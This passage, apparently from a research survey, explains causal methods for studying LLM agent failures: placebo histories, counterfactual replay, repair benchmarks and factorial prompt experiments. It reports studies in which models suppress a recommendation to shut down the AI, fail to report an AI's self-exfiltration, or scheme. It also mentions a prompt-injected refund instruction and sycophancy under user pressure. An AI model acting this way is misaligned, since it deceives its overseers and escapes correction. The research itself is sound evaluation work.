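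The summaries' short length doesn't fully explain this. At the last decision in a run, the agent correctly recognized that it should stop in 44.6% of samples when it saw a summary limited to 2,000 tokens, 77.2% when it saw only the most recent text within the same limit, and 66.6% when it saw the full history. The experiments don't fully show what is wrong with the summaries, which may omit a fact, distort how much of the task is done, or contain the right information in a form the agent fails to use.

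### Matching length, position and style

Almost every edit to a history changes more than its meaning, and a placebo history has to share these incidental changes.

Length is the easiest property to match. Li and colleagues replaced all the intermediate answers at once with "Acknowledged", and as a check they also tried repeating the word to match the word count of each answer. In 264 conversations, the repeated word raised the score by 0.068 and the single word raised it by 0.069, so the gain did not come from shortening the history. However, the token counts still differed substantially for Qwen3-14B, because only the word counts were matched. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend matching the number of turns and the number of tokens, counted with the model's own tokenizer.

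Position matters because a model may give more weight to what it has just read. In the speaker experiment, the repeated claim came directly before the request for an audit, so the control's copy had to go in the same place. In the Trust Game, the invented rounds were always the oldest, so replacing more rounds also brought the invented record closer to the present. Replacing 40 early rounds in one arm and 40 late ones in another would separate the effect of position from the effect of number. In general, a placebo's neutral text should go exactly where the edited text goes in the treated arm.

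The style of the original history is harder to preserve. A researcher's correction may not match the agent's style, 78 identical rounds are more uniform than any real game, and repeating "Acknowledged" introduces a new pattern. The model may even detect that it did not write the text. To give a placebo the same flaw, the same editor can rewrite an equally long passage without changing its meaning. If the rewriting alone alters the agent's behavior, the effect of the repair is only the difference between the two edited arms. Alternatively, researchers can sample the agent's own answer repeatedly until a correct one appears, and use that as the repair.

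Pakhomov and Nijkamp have designed, but not run, an experiment with eight arms that would combine several of these controls. It makes three main comparisons of the agent's success rate p:

- **Length:** p(short, verified summary of the state) − p(long history with inert content)
- **Errors:** p(own history with errors repaired) − p(own history unedited)
- **Speaker:** p(errors in the agent's own turns) − p(identical text attributed to an earlier agent)

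The three differences may not add up to the agent's total decline over a long run, because each comparison uses different text. A large length effect would be a reason to shorten the history, a large error effect would be a reason to correct the mistakes in it, and a large speaker effect would be a reason to change how the harness labels earlier messages.

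## Restoring a run and changing one step

Counterfactual replay takes a finished run back to an earlier step, changes what the agent did there, and lets it continue. The later messages, files and records all come from the new continuation, so the history and the world stay consistent with each other. The result is therefore the total effect of the changed action. The procedure is:

1. Record a run with every action and observation.
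2. Choose a step t, and restore the conversation, files and environment to their state just before it.
3. In one arm, replace the action at step t or let the agent choose again.
4. In the other arm, repeat the original action.
5. Let the same agent continue k times in each arm, with the same model and settings.
6. Score every continuation, and subtract the success rate with the original action from the rate with the changed one.

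Several published methods skip step 4 and compare the new runs with the original failure, so they can mistake luck for a repair.

### Five operations

Causal Agent Replay, which Shah released in June 2026, has five operations for changing a run at step t.

| Operation | What it does | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| do_resample | Lets the same agent choose its action again | The agent reconsiders just before it pays |
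| do_action | Forces a particular action | The agent opens the current returns policy instead of paying |
| do_observation | Replaces a tool's result | The order lookup returns the correct purchase date |
| do_context | Edits the history | The old message gives the limit as 30 days |
| do_policy | Switches to another model from this step on | A different model handles the rest of the request |

After any of these changes, the agent makes all its later decisions again. The operations differ in how much they change. For example, do_observation corrects the purchase date in one tool result but leaves the damaged record in the database, so an agent that looks up the order again will see two different dates.

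### Redrawing a step and the point of commitment

Redrawing an action doesn't require knowing the right action, so Shah uses it to search a failed run for the cause of the failure. For each step, the tool keeps the earlier actions, lets the agent choose again at that step, and estimates how much less often the run fails.

However, as in the earlier example of steps 2 and 9, an irrelevant early step also seems to have an effect, because the agent chooses again at every later step. In a failed run, the measured effect of redrawing step t is the agent's success rate from the state before t. This rate is usually highest near the start, so the size of the effect can't be used to identify which step caused the failure.

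Shah addresses this with a "point of commitment" rule, which selects the latest step where the confidence interval for the effect excludes zero. Choosing again at that step can still save the run, but doing so at any later step makes no measurable difference.

The rule works well when one decision determines the outcome. Shah's example is a support agent that reads a customer message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent decides to refund at one step and makes the payment at the next. Redrawing the payment step doesn't change the outcome because the agent has already decided, so the rule selects the decision step.

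The rule can mislead when a bad decision leaves some chance of recovery. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time from any point up to step 3, where it misreads the policy. After that it succeeds 10% of the time, until it pays the refund at step 12 and can no longer succeed. With ten continuations per step, the experimenters probably couldn't distinguish 10% from zero, and the rule would select step 3. With 100, they could, and the rule would select step 12. More data would move the selection away from the misreading, even though the misreading caused most of the drop in the success rate.

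Measurements by Shen and colleagues suggest that an agent often loses its last chance of success some time after the largest fall in its success rate. They define the point of no return as the step from which they can be confident that the success rate stays below 15%. In 47 failed runs of their agent based on Qwen3.6-27B, this point came a median of six steps after the largest fall. In 30 of those runs, no single step accounted for even half of the total loss. The point-of-commitment rule would still select one step in such a run, but that step would mark the end of a gradual decline.

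Redrawing reveals little when the agent makes the same mistake nearly every time, and Shen and colleagues' success rates have the same limitation. Their agent failed 28 of 150 tasks in all eight attempts.

Shah tested the tool on two synthetic models, small simulations with a known causal structure. In the first, only the middle of three steps decides the outcome, and the rule correctly selected that step. In the second, the run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and a third step is irrelevant. The tool estimated Shapley shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for the third. The estimated total was 0.909, and the exact total is 0.91.

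The exact value is the difference in failure probability between the recorded run, which failed, and runs in which the agent redraws every step. In those runs, each of the two steps goes wrong with probability 0.3, so both do with probability 0.3² = 0.09, and the difference is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. Adding up the effects of redrawing one step at a time would overstate the total. Redrawing the earlier step also redraws the later one, for an effect of 0.91, and redrawing the later step alone has an effect of 0.70, for a sum of 1.61.

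Shah reports no other validation. The two simulations show that the estimates are right when the true structure is known, but they can't show whether the tool finds the cause of a real agent's failure.

### Scoring a repair against a placebo

*ReplayRCA*, from October 2026, uses replay to test how well models diagnose failures. A diagnosing model reads a whole run and is told only that the run failed. It names one step and one replacement action. The experimenters restore the run to that step, carry out the replacement, and let the original agent finish the job.

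The runs take place in OpsWorld, a simulated back office of an online retailer, where agents compensate customers for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. The tasks contain traps such as an outdated policy or a relevant memo with an uninformative title. A program checks the final state exactly, and refunds must be correct to the cent. The experimenters delete or shorten any free text in the replacement action so that the diagnosing model can't use it to give the agent instructions.

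The score, called causal repair, is:

ρ(t, a′) = (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

Here a′ is the replacement action, aₜ is the agent's original action, and Yⱼ is 1 if continuation j passes the check and 0 if it fails. Each arm has k = 5 continuations. The second term is a paired placebo, in which the experimenters restore the same step in the same way but repeat the original action. It removes the successes the agent would have had anyway on a second try.

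In an invented version of the refund case, the shop's agent opens an outdated help page at step 12 and pays the refund at step 15. A diagnosing model proposes opening the current policy at step 12 instead. With that change, the agent correctly refuses the refund in four of five continuations, compared with one of five after the original action. In that one, it refuses because it happens to check a second page.

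Causal repair = 4/5 − 1/5 = 60 percentage points

A comparison with the original failure would have given 80 points. Another diagnosing model proposes a different action at step 2. Three of five continuations succeed with that action, but three of five also succeed with the original action, so the score is zero.

Five continuations per arm are too few to judge one repair. If the replacement had no effect, Fisher's exact test gives about a 21% chance of a gap at least as large as four against one. The benchmark's results therefore depend on averages over many failures.

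### Thirteen models and 62 failures

The benchmark contains 62 failures by three small models: 41 by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 11 by Claude Haiku 5.5 and 10 by GPT-6 Luna. A calibration kept only persistent failures, in which the agent failed at least two of three new attempts at the task and replaying its own action at the first irreversible step succeeded at most once in five tries. The scores therefore apply to mistakes that the agent tends to repeat, and a typical failure might leave less room for improvement over the placebo.

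Of the 13 diagnosing models, Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63). Kimi K3 and Gemini 4 Argon followed at +48.4, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the order is not a reliable ranking. The four Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning effort, and Haiku 5.5 rose to +47.4 in a separate test at the highest setting.

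When the experimenters picked a step at random and repeated the agent's original action, the run succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without a placebo for comparison, this would have looked like a repair rate of 27.7%, but the causal repair score was −0.6. At the steps that the 13 models chose, the placebo succeeded 19% of the time in the first quarter of a run and never at the last step, so subtracting one average rate from every repair would favor early interventions.

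One failure shows how much the exact action matters. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, but its final email was missing or incomplete. Nine diagnosing models replaced the email at step 43 and scored +60 or +80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund at step 42 and scored −60, because three of five continuations succeeded with the original refund and none succeeded with the changed one. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the agent look up an order at step 34, and both scored +60.

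Some replacements do part of the agent's work, for example by issuing the correct refund. Others make the agent read something it had skipped, then let it decide what to do. Both types worked about equally well, with average scores of +46.5 for redoing the faulty operation and +41.1 for reading, so the high scores don't come only from diagnosing models completing the task themselves.

*ReplayRCA* also tested always choosing the last step, a shortcut that works on some label-based benchmarks. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose any step and +28.1 when it had to act at the last one, a loss of 17.1 points (p = 0.004). When models could choose any step and chose the last, 90% of the continuations succeeded, presumably because they chose it mainly when the only fault was at the end.

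Even after averaging, there were five failures that no model diagnosed successfully. Individual diagnoses were also unstable. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same 62 failures twice, it chose the same step only 74% of the time, and its score on a given failure changed by 21 points on average.

### Explaining a failure and preventing it

In the benchmark's second track, a model supervises the agent live. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor can let the agent proceed or replace the action with another. It can intervene only once and does not know how the run will end. Of the 87 runs, 25 would have succeeded without intervention, which tests whether the supervisor intervenes unnecessarily. Each intervention deducts five points from its score.

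Four models took part in both tracks. The table compares their causal repair on the 62 failing runs, without the cost of intervening.

| Model | After the run | Live | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 (−23 to −5) |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 (−14 to +6) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 (−10 to +7) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 (−8 to +14) |

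Only GPT-6.1 Sol had a significant gap between explaining failures afterwards and supervising live. It was among the better models at explaining failures but the weakest of the five live supervisors. The fifth supervisor, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored +43.5 live, close to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company that chose its supervisor by how well it explained past failures could choose badly, though one gap among four models doesn't show how often this would happen.

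All five supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so most of the difference between them came from when they intervened and what they did. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early, and 81% of its interventions in failing runs made the agent read something, compared with 41% to 48% for the others. After reading, the agent still had to make the decision and could repeat its mistake.

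The restriction to irreversible actions probably does not explain the gap, because 90% of GPT-6.1 Sol's valid choices after the fact were also at such actions. But the live supervisor also has neither the rest of the run nor the information that the run failed, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. Another arm could show the model only the run up to an irreversible action, but tell it that the run would fail.

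*BenchTrace* (2026) found a related gap when agents reflected on their own failures. Agents that correctly identified the failing step avoided the failure more often in a later test only when they had also correctly diagnosed what went wrong. Otherwise, they tended to do worse. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that knowing where a run went wrong helps little without knowing what to do instead.

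### How other replay methods deal with luck

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how many failures disappear without any repair. They studied 536 failures from multi-agent systems that used DeepSeek V4 Flash for web tasks. Rerunning the whole task without guidance led to success within three attempts in 6.90% of cases. They also reran 54 runs that had originally succeeded, and 39 of these failed at least once in three reruns.

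A rerun can pass the check with the fault still present. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but the agents could not extract the weather data. In an unguided rerun, they gave the accepted answer, 30%, but acknowledged that they had relied on general historical patterns.

Luan and colleagues' tool, SymTrace, allows a more controlled comparison. It restarts the system and feeds it the recorded model and tool results up to a chosen step, then lets it run live. Intervening once at a step with visible symptoms repaired 20.15% of the failures, compared with 3.73% at a random step and 1.31% at the last step. The symptom-based method also gave the agents advice that fit the symptom, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the choice of step.

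The share of repairs due to luck varies widely between systems. *MASIF* (2026) compared correcting a step with a replay that changed nothing. In one configuration, with math problems, 42.1% of the failed runs succeeded when replayed unchanged, and correcting the step had no clear additional benefit. In four of the seven configurations, the correction helped substantially. Experimenters therefore have to measure the rate of lucky recoveries in the system under test rather than take it from another study.

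This makes some earlier repair rates hard to interpret. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested diagnoses by editing a plan or an instruction in a failed run and resuming the run three times. With GPT-4o as the agents' model, 17.6% of the resumed runs succeeded on two sets of harder tasks, 27.5% on a set of easier ones, and 49.0% on math problems. *DoVer* did not replay the runs unchanged for comparison. Its math problems came from the same source as those in *MASIF*, and its agent system was of the same type. The setups differ too much to subtract 42.1% from 49.0%, but luck could account for much of the 49.0%.

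*DoVer* is more careful about failed repairs. It counts a diagnosis as refuted only if the agents carried out the edit in at least two of three runs and still made little progress. In one case, the edit told a browsing agent to jump to the end of an article, but the agent had no tool that could do this. The run failed again, which was no evidence against the diagnosis, so Ma and colleagues classified the result as inconclusive. Between 29% and 67% of the tests were inconclusive, depending on the task set. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, three previously inconclusive cases became solvable.

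*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) calls a step responsible if any of three proposed replacements turns the failure into a success. Allowing three attempts makes success by chance more likely. If an agent would succeed 20% of the time without any correction, at least one of three attempts would succeed 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the time, even if the replacements had no effect.

*CausalFlow* reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%), but only the 201 repairs on programming tasks were checked by running the corrected solution. For the other 354, a model predicted whether the repair would work. The prompts for proposing repairs also contained the correct answer. Without the answer, the repair rate fell by 21 percentage points on difficult search questions and 6 on medical ones, hardly changed on arithmetic problems, and rose slightly on programming tasks. The agents used Gemini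 2.0 Flash Lite, GPT-5 Chat or Gemini 3 Flash Preview, depending on the task.

*VERSE* adds a second replay and counts a repair only if both succeed. If each replay has a 20% chance of succeeding by luck, this lowers the rate of false repairs from 20% to 4%, though it also rejects some real repairs that don't work every time. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses replay to improve the diagnosis. It corrects a suspected step, checks whether the outcome changes, and uses the result to revise its choice of step. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, *REFLECT* also includes placebo controls and controls with the wrong step, but these used temperature 0.2, while the main reruns used temperature 0.

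Who&When Pro works in the opposite direction, starting from successful runs and inserting an error. *ReCast* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro kept only the runs that then failed, which gave 12,326 failures across 15 agent frameworks. The location of each inserted error is certain, but it is less certain that the error caused the failure, because many successful runs in Luan and colleagues' experiment failed when rerun without any added error. Replaying the same step without the error would show how often the run fails anyway.

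Most of these methods would need further safeguards to work on an agent with real customers, because each continuation takes real actions. Shah's demonstrations use mocked tools for this reason. The methods also assume that the restored run matches the original, which requires a separate check.

### Repairs and causes

A successful replay shows that a different action would have rescued the run, but the original action may not be where the failure started. In an example from *ReplayRCA*, an agent skips the returns policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making the agent read the policy or correcting the refund can repair the run, and the benchmark accepts both. *ReplayRCA* justifies this on the grounds that an operator mainly cares whether a correction works.

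That standard is sensible for a live supervisor who has to stop a wrong payment, but less useful to developers who have to prevent the next one. In the headphone refund, replacing the payment with a refusal would work almost every time, but it would leave the incorrect note, the faulty script and the damaged record in place, so the next customer with a similar request could still get a wrong refund.

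The earliest step at which a repair works may not be a mistake. Suppose the agent starts by greeting the customer, and the experimenter replaces the greeting with a lookup of the current policy. The agent then correctly refuses the refund. The run improved because the lookup gave the agent information it would otherwise have lacked, even though the greeting was not a mistake.

A neutral replacement can separate these explanations, much as an irrelevant note does in a memory experiment. With invented success rates at two different steps:

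| Action at the step | Greeting the customer | Opening the outdated policy |
|---|---|---|
| Original action | 10% | 10% |
| Neutral action | 10% | 70% |
| Looking up the current policy | 90% | 90% |

Replacing the original action with the lookup raises the success rate by 80 points at both steps, so a benchmark that makes only this comparison would give both repairs the same score. But replacing the greeting with the neutral action changes nothing, while taking the neutral action instead of opening the outdated policy raises the success rate by 60 points, so only the outdated policy did harm. The neutral action has to be one the agent might plausibly take, since an unusual action could itself affect the run.

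Some failures have no single cause. If the note and the script both contain the 60-day limit, the experimenter has to correct both. But if the agent pays only when the customer insists and the order record is also wrong, changing either condition is enough. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore looks for the smallest sets of changes that repair a run. Unlike a ranking of individual steps, these sets can show which changes are needed together and which are alternatives.

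Ma and colleagues encountered the same difficulty when they reviewed 29 cases from Who&When. They considered the labeled answer uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had tried several plans in one run, and each plan could have its own decisive mistake.

The evidence from Shen and colleagues also casts doubt on whether every failure has a decisive step. In simulated repeats of their measurements, even the full sampling procedure identified the exact step with the largest fall only 28% of the time. Gradual failures involve several small losses, and chance determines which one looks largest.

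A large fall in the success rate may come well before any visible error. The largest fall came a median of 28% of the way through a run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. In one run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations started before a file search and in none of 32 started after it, because the search led it to the wrong part of the program. Someone reading the transcript would be more likely to notice the faulty edit that followed.

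An operator can also rescue some runs without diagnosing them. For each of 30 failed runs, Shen and colleagues found the point at which starting over looked clearly better than continuing. They then restarted the task from the beginning, allowing only as many steps as the original run had left. The new runs succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. Restarting discards the whole run, including whatever caused the failure, so a success doesn't show which step was at fault.

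Testing a suspected cause in both directions gives stronger evidence. In the refund case, the experimenter can remove the suspected note from the failed run, then add the same note to a run that was going well. If wrong refunds become less common in the first test and more common in the second, the note affects the agent's decisions in both situations. The experimenter can then continue each repaired run with several new customers. If only the payment was corrected, the agent could still issue wrong refunds later, but correcting the note should make them less common if no other copy of the wrong limit remains.

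## Changing tools, instructions and situation

An experimenter can also change what the agent can do or read now without changing its past. Such interface-level interventions include adding or removing a tool, rewording a tool's description or the system instructions, announcing that a person will review the agent's work, stating a goal, and connecting the agent to other agents. In the refund case, the shop could restore the run to just before the customer asks for a refund and, in one arm, add "A manager reviews every refund" to the instructions. The old message, the note, the script and the order record stay the same in both arms.

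If the added sentence prevents wrong refunds, the shop can start using it the same day. But the experiment doesn't explain the original mistake, because the note and the script still contain the wrong limit. The shop would learn even less from removing the refund tool. Wrong refunds would stop because the agent couldn't issue them, but it might still make the same mistake with any other tool that moves money.

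These experiments need placebos too, since any new text might affect the agent. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) had models choose one of six actions when a single field of the prompt determined the correct one. Qwen2.5-32B chose correctly 99.8% of the time with the full prompt and 3.7% of the time without that field. Other arms served as placebos, changing only details that should not affect the choice. Jia uses "causal" only for the effect of the altered prompt on the action. The experiment does not show how the model reached its decision, or whether its written reasoning describes that process.

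### Many factors in one experiment

Suppose the shop wants to test 12 changes and can do 1,300 runs. It could use 13 arms of 100 runs, one with no changes and one for each change. It would estimate each effect from 100 runs with the change and 100 without it.

In a factorial design, the experimenter varies all the factors in the same set of runs, for example by tossing a coin for each of the 12 changes before every run. Each change is then present in about 650 runs and absent from about 650, so every run helps to estimate every effect. Randomization balances the other 11 factors between the two groups.

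The 13 arms measure the effect of each change with everything else at its usual setting, while the factorial design measures its average effect across the settings of the other factors. Only the factorial design can reveal interactions between factors. A full factorial design has 4,096 combinations for 12 yes-or-no factors, but a random sample of them is enough to estimate the average effects.

### Twelve factors and 23 models

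*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) used this approach at the UK AI Security Institute to study when models act in ways people would disapprove of. Each of its 11 environments, built from six basic scenarios, gives the model an opportunity for such unsanctioned behavior. In one, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive can suppress a recommendation to discontinue the AI. In another, a model acting as a security analyst can fail to report that an AI has copied itself out of the company's systems.

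The experimenters varied 12 factors and called six of them strategic, because those six should matter to an AI that pursues goals and weighs the consequences of its actions.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the instructions give the AI a goal | Instructions about avoiding misaligned behavior |
| Whether the AI's goal conflicts with what people want | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
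| Whether the AI faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | Date of the scenario |
| Whether people can see its reasoning | Name of the tags around its reasoning |

Some factors had as many as eight values, so an environment with all 12 allowed about 7.4 million combinations. The experimenters drew combinations at random and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models:

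- **Anthropic:** Claude 3.5 Haiku, 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5
- **OpenAI:** GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, o3, o4-mini, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b
- **Google:** Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and its preview version
- **Meta:** Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick

They estimated the effects with a logistic model, which turns a sum of contributions into a probability:

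P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)]))

Here F₁ to F₁₂ are the factor settings, and cᵢ(Fᵢ) is the contribution of factor i at its current setting. The intercept b sets the general level of unsanctioned behavior and varies by model and environment.

The model's effects are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the number by which a change multiplies the odds. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of runs, and a stated goal has an odds ratio of 2:

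1. The original odds are 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111.
2. The goal doubles them to 0.222.
3. The new probability is 0.222 / (1 + 0.222) = 18.2%.

The same odds ratio would raise a rate of 50% to 66.7%. It corresponds to adding 0.69 to the sum in the formula, because e^0.69 ≈ 2. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer this scale because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much larger relative change than one from 50% to 54%, although both are four percentage points. To predict its losses, a company still has to convert the result back into percentages.

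The largest effects came from stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions against misaligned behavior, and instructions about acting independently. When a stated goal or a goal conflict had a clear effect in a particular model and environment, it increased unsanctioned behavior 92% of the time. Whether an unsanctioned action would work made little difference. This is some evidence that consequences didn't strongly guide the models, but the cues about whether an action would work were often subtle, while those about threats and conflicts could fill several paragraphs.

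To compare the two groups of factors, the experimenters measured how well the logistic model predicted behavior with only the strategic factors (A), only the non-strategic ones (B), both (C) and neither (D):

Strategic share = ½ × [(A − D) + (C − B)] / (C − D)

This is the Shapley value from the refund case, applied to two groups of factors instead of two faults. The strategic share averaged slightly over half and was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. It showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

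An equal split means that strategy explains half of what the 12 factors can predict about unsanctioned behavior, not half of all unsanctioned behavior. In a few selected cases, a larger model that also included details specific to each environment captured about half of the predictable variation on average, and the 12 factors alone often captured much less. The split also depends on which factors the experimenters chose and how forcefully they presented them.

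More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflicts, but this result depends heavily on one environment, in which a user asks the AI to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict and often failed to when there was one, but many of these failures were requests for the user to confirm. When Järviniemi and colleagues excluded this environment and three others with ambiguous behavior, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models.

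### When one odds ratio is not enough

The formula gives each change a single odds ratio, whatever the other factors are. That would be wrong in the two-fault refund case, where the odds ratio for the bad history is 2.7 with clean records and 4.75 with bad ones, even though the bad history multiplies the refund rate by the same amount in both.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran only one exploratory test for interactions, which found nothing significant. In *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, An, Song and colleagues (2026) designed their experiment to test for interactions. They combined a system instruction that put either accuracy or the user's satisfaction first with four kinds of pressure from the user, each present or absent. They tried all 32 combinations on about 30,000 multiple-choice questions and measured how often the model accepted a wrong answer the user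 had suggested.

One kind of pressure was telling the model to treat the user's description of reality as correct. Averaged over the two system instructions, this had no significant effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the coefficients imply that it multiplied the odds of accepting the wrong answer by about 3.6 under the accuracy instruction and by about 0.4 under the satisfaction instruction. A statistical model without interaction terms would not have shown either effect, because they nearly cancel out.

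The same change can also have opposite effects on different models. Ordering the model to obey made Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max more accurate, but made GPT-5 and three smaller Qwen3 models less accurate. The experiment used single questions, so it doesn't show whether this also happens in agents that use tools.

### Scenarios tuned until the model misbehaves

Järviniemi and colleagues usually saw no unsanctioned behavior in the first versions of their environments, so they had to modify the environments until some appeared. This creates a risk of circular analysis, in which researchers use the same behavior to choose a scenario and to test what causes that behavior.

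For example, suppose researchers write 50 versions of a story in which a company plans to replace an AI agent. The agent misbehaves in 30% of runs with one version and almost never with the others. The researchers keep that version and delete the threat of replacement, and the rate falls to 1%. Changing the company's name might have lowered the rate just as much, because the chosen version may have worked only with its exact combination of details. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that the threat caused the misbehavior. This is regression to the mean, as in the experiment that reset long data analyses partway through.

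When Järviniemi and colleagues modified an environment, they tested it on randomly chosen combinations of the 12 factors, not just on the combination most likely to cause trouble. They also chose the models at random, to avoid tuning the environment to one model. A modification therefore had to increase unsanctioned behavior in general, both with and without a threat.

The precautions were incomplete because the random draws favored conditions that the experimenters expected to cause trouble. For example, 75% of samples included a goal conflict and 89% included a stated goal. The tuning was therefore based mostly on those conditions and may have exaggerated their effects, although Järviniemi and colleagues do not consider this a major limitation. Even with balanced tuning, they would still have selected the environments for bad behavior, so the environments may not resemble ordinary use.

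*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair et al., 2026) did not take these precautions. It gave agents a long-term goal and a hint to pursue it, and kept a scenario only if at least one of four models then schemed, meaning it secretly pursued a misaligned goal. On the 400 scenarios kept, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet schemed 74% to 81% of the time with a goal but no hint. With no goal, hint or pressure, the tested models schemed 22% to 32% of the time.

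Some of that difference is probably real, but the selection favors scenarios in which the goal has an effect. The judge also counts pursuit of a long-term goal as evidence of scheming, so giving the agent such a goal makes a positive verdict more likely. Choosing the scenarios under randomly assigned conditions and then measuring the effect in new runs would give a fairer estimate.

### Twenty extra tools

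A tool's description in the prompt can affect an agent even if the agent never uses the tool. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested this in 4,416 trials with 12 models. The agent investigated a fault in a web application and, on its second turn, read eight rules about the format of its replies. Three rules required something, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25 turns, the agent had to write a long summary, and a program checked it against the rules.

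The arms differed only in the tools registered:

- **No added tools.** The agent had three tools for reading files, running commands and searching logs.
- **Added tools.** It also had 20 cloud-computing tools, whose descriptions took up roughly 10,000 tokens. They were present for up to nine turns, including the one with the summary.
- **Padding.** It had 20 monitoring tools with equally complex descriptions but no cloud or security content.

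Comparing the first two arms gives the effect of adding the cloud tools. The padding arm helps to separate the effect of the tools' content from the effect of the extra text. The lengths are imperfectly matched, since the padding descriptions averaged 620 tokens and the cloud descriptions averaged 482.

Gamage recorded how often four models followed each rule. Each cell in the table gives the rate without added tools, then the rate with them.

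| Replies that followed the rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3: no bullet points | 73% → 50% | 33% → 43% | 20% → 20% |
| Mistral Large 3: no code blocks | 100% → 97% | 77% → 73% | 53% → 60% |
| Mistral Large 3: incident number | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B: no bullet points | 60% → 10% | 27% → 7% | 10% → 7% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B: closing audit mark | 47% → 17% | 40% → 40% | 33% → 37% |
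| Nemotron 120B: no bullet points | 77% → 43% | 60% → 23% | 63% → 40% |
| Nemotron 120B: incident number | 37% → 70% | 97% → 77% | 100% → 93% |
| Gemma 4 31B: no bullet points | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% |

In the paper's main result, Mistral Large 3's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while the model always included the incident number. No tools were added, so the decline is an effect of a longer conversation. A monitor that checked only for the incident number would have missed it.

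The broader claim that prohibitions decay and requirements persist is less well supported. Mistral Large 3 still followed the other three prohibitions at least 87% of the time, and Qwen 3.5 often left out the required closing audit mark. All eight rules concern format, so the experiment does not show whether a ban on revealing passwords would weaken in the same way.

Gamage suggests that the rules lose influence as text accumulates after them. But the agent's earlier replies also remain in its prompt, and it may be following their example, whether they include the incident number or a forbidden bullet list. Replacing those replies with compliant ones would distinguish between the two explanations.

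Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B had a padding arm. Gamage attributes 62% of the added tools' effect on Gemini, and all of their effect on Llama, to the content of the descriptions. But both effects were small. The added tools raised the share of replies that broke at least one rule by 12.7 percentage points for Gemini and 7.3 for Llama. With 180 trials per arm, an approximate 95% interval for Llama runs from −1 to 16 points, so the tools may have had no effect on it. Gamage also chose these two models because they had shown the largest and most consistent gaps so far, so luck probably inflated those gaps.

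### Links between agents

Connecting an agent to others changes what it reads and what it is responsible for. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. In one task, each single agent or team built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught.

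In the basic team, the programmers couldn't message each other. The experimenters added a group chat, had the manager write a safety document, put one programmer (the safety lead) in charge of the whole system's safety, or used both the document and the safety lead. The figures below show the change in safety score from the basic team, in percentage points.

| | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Document and lead | Single agent |
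|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | +54.2 | +53.5 | +78.9 | +84.2 | +59.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +15.9 | +15.8 | +23.1 | +29.0 | +35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.8 | +7.3 | +37.6 | +36.1 | +34.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.3 | +5.3 | +15.9 | +19.1 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | +6.3 | +10.5 | −0.6 | +10.9 | +4.7 |
| All five | +12.5 | +15.2 | +26.4 | +31.8 | +24.1 |

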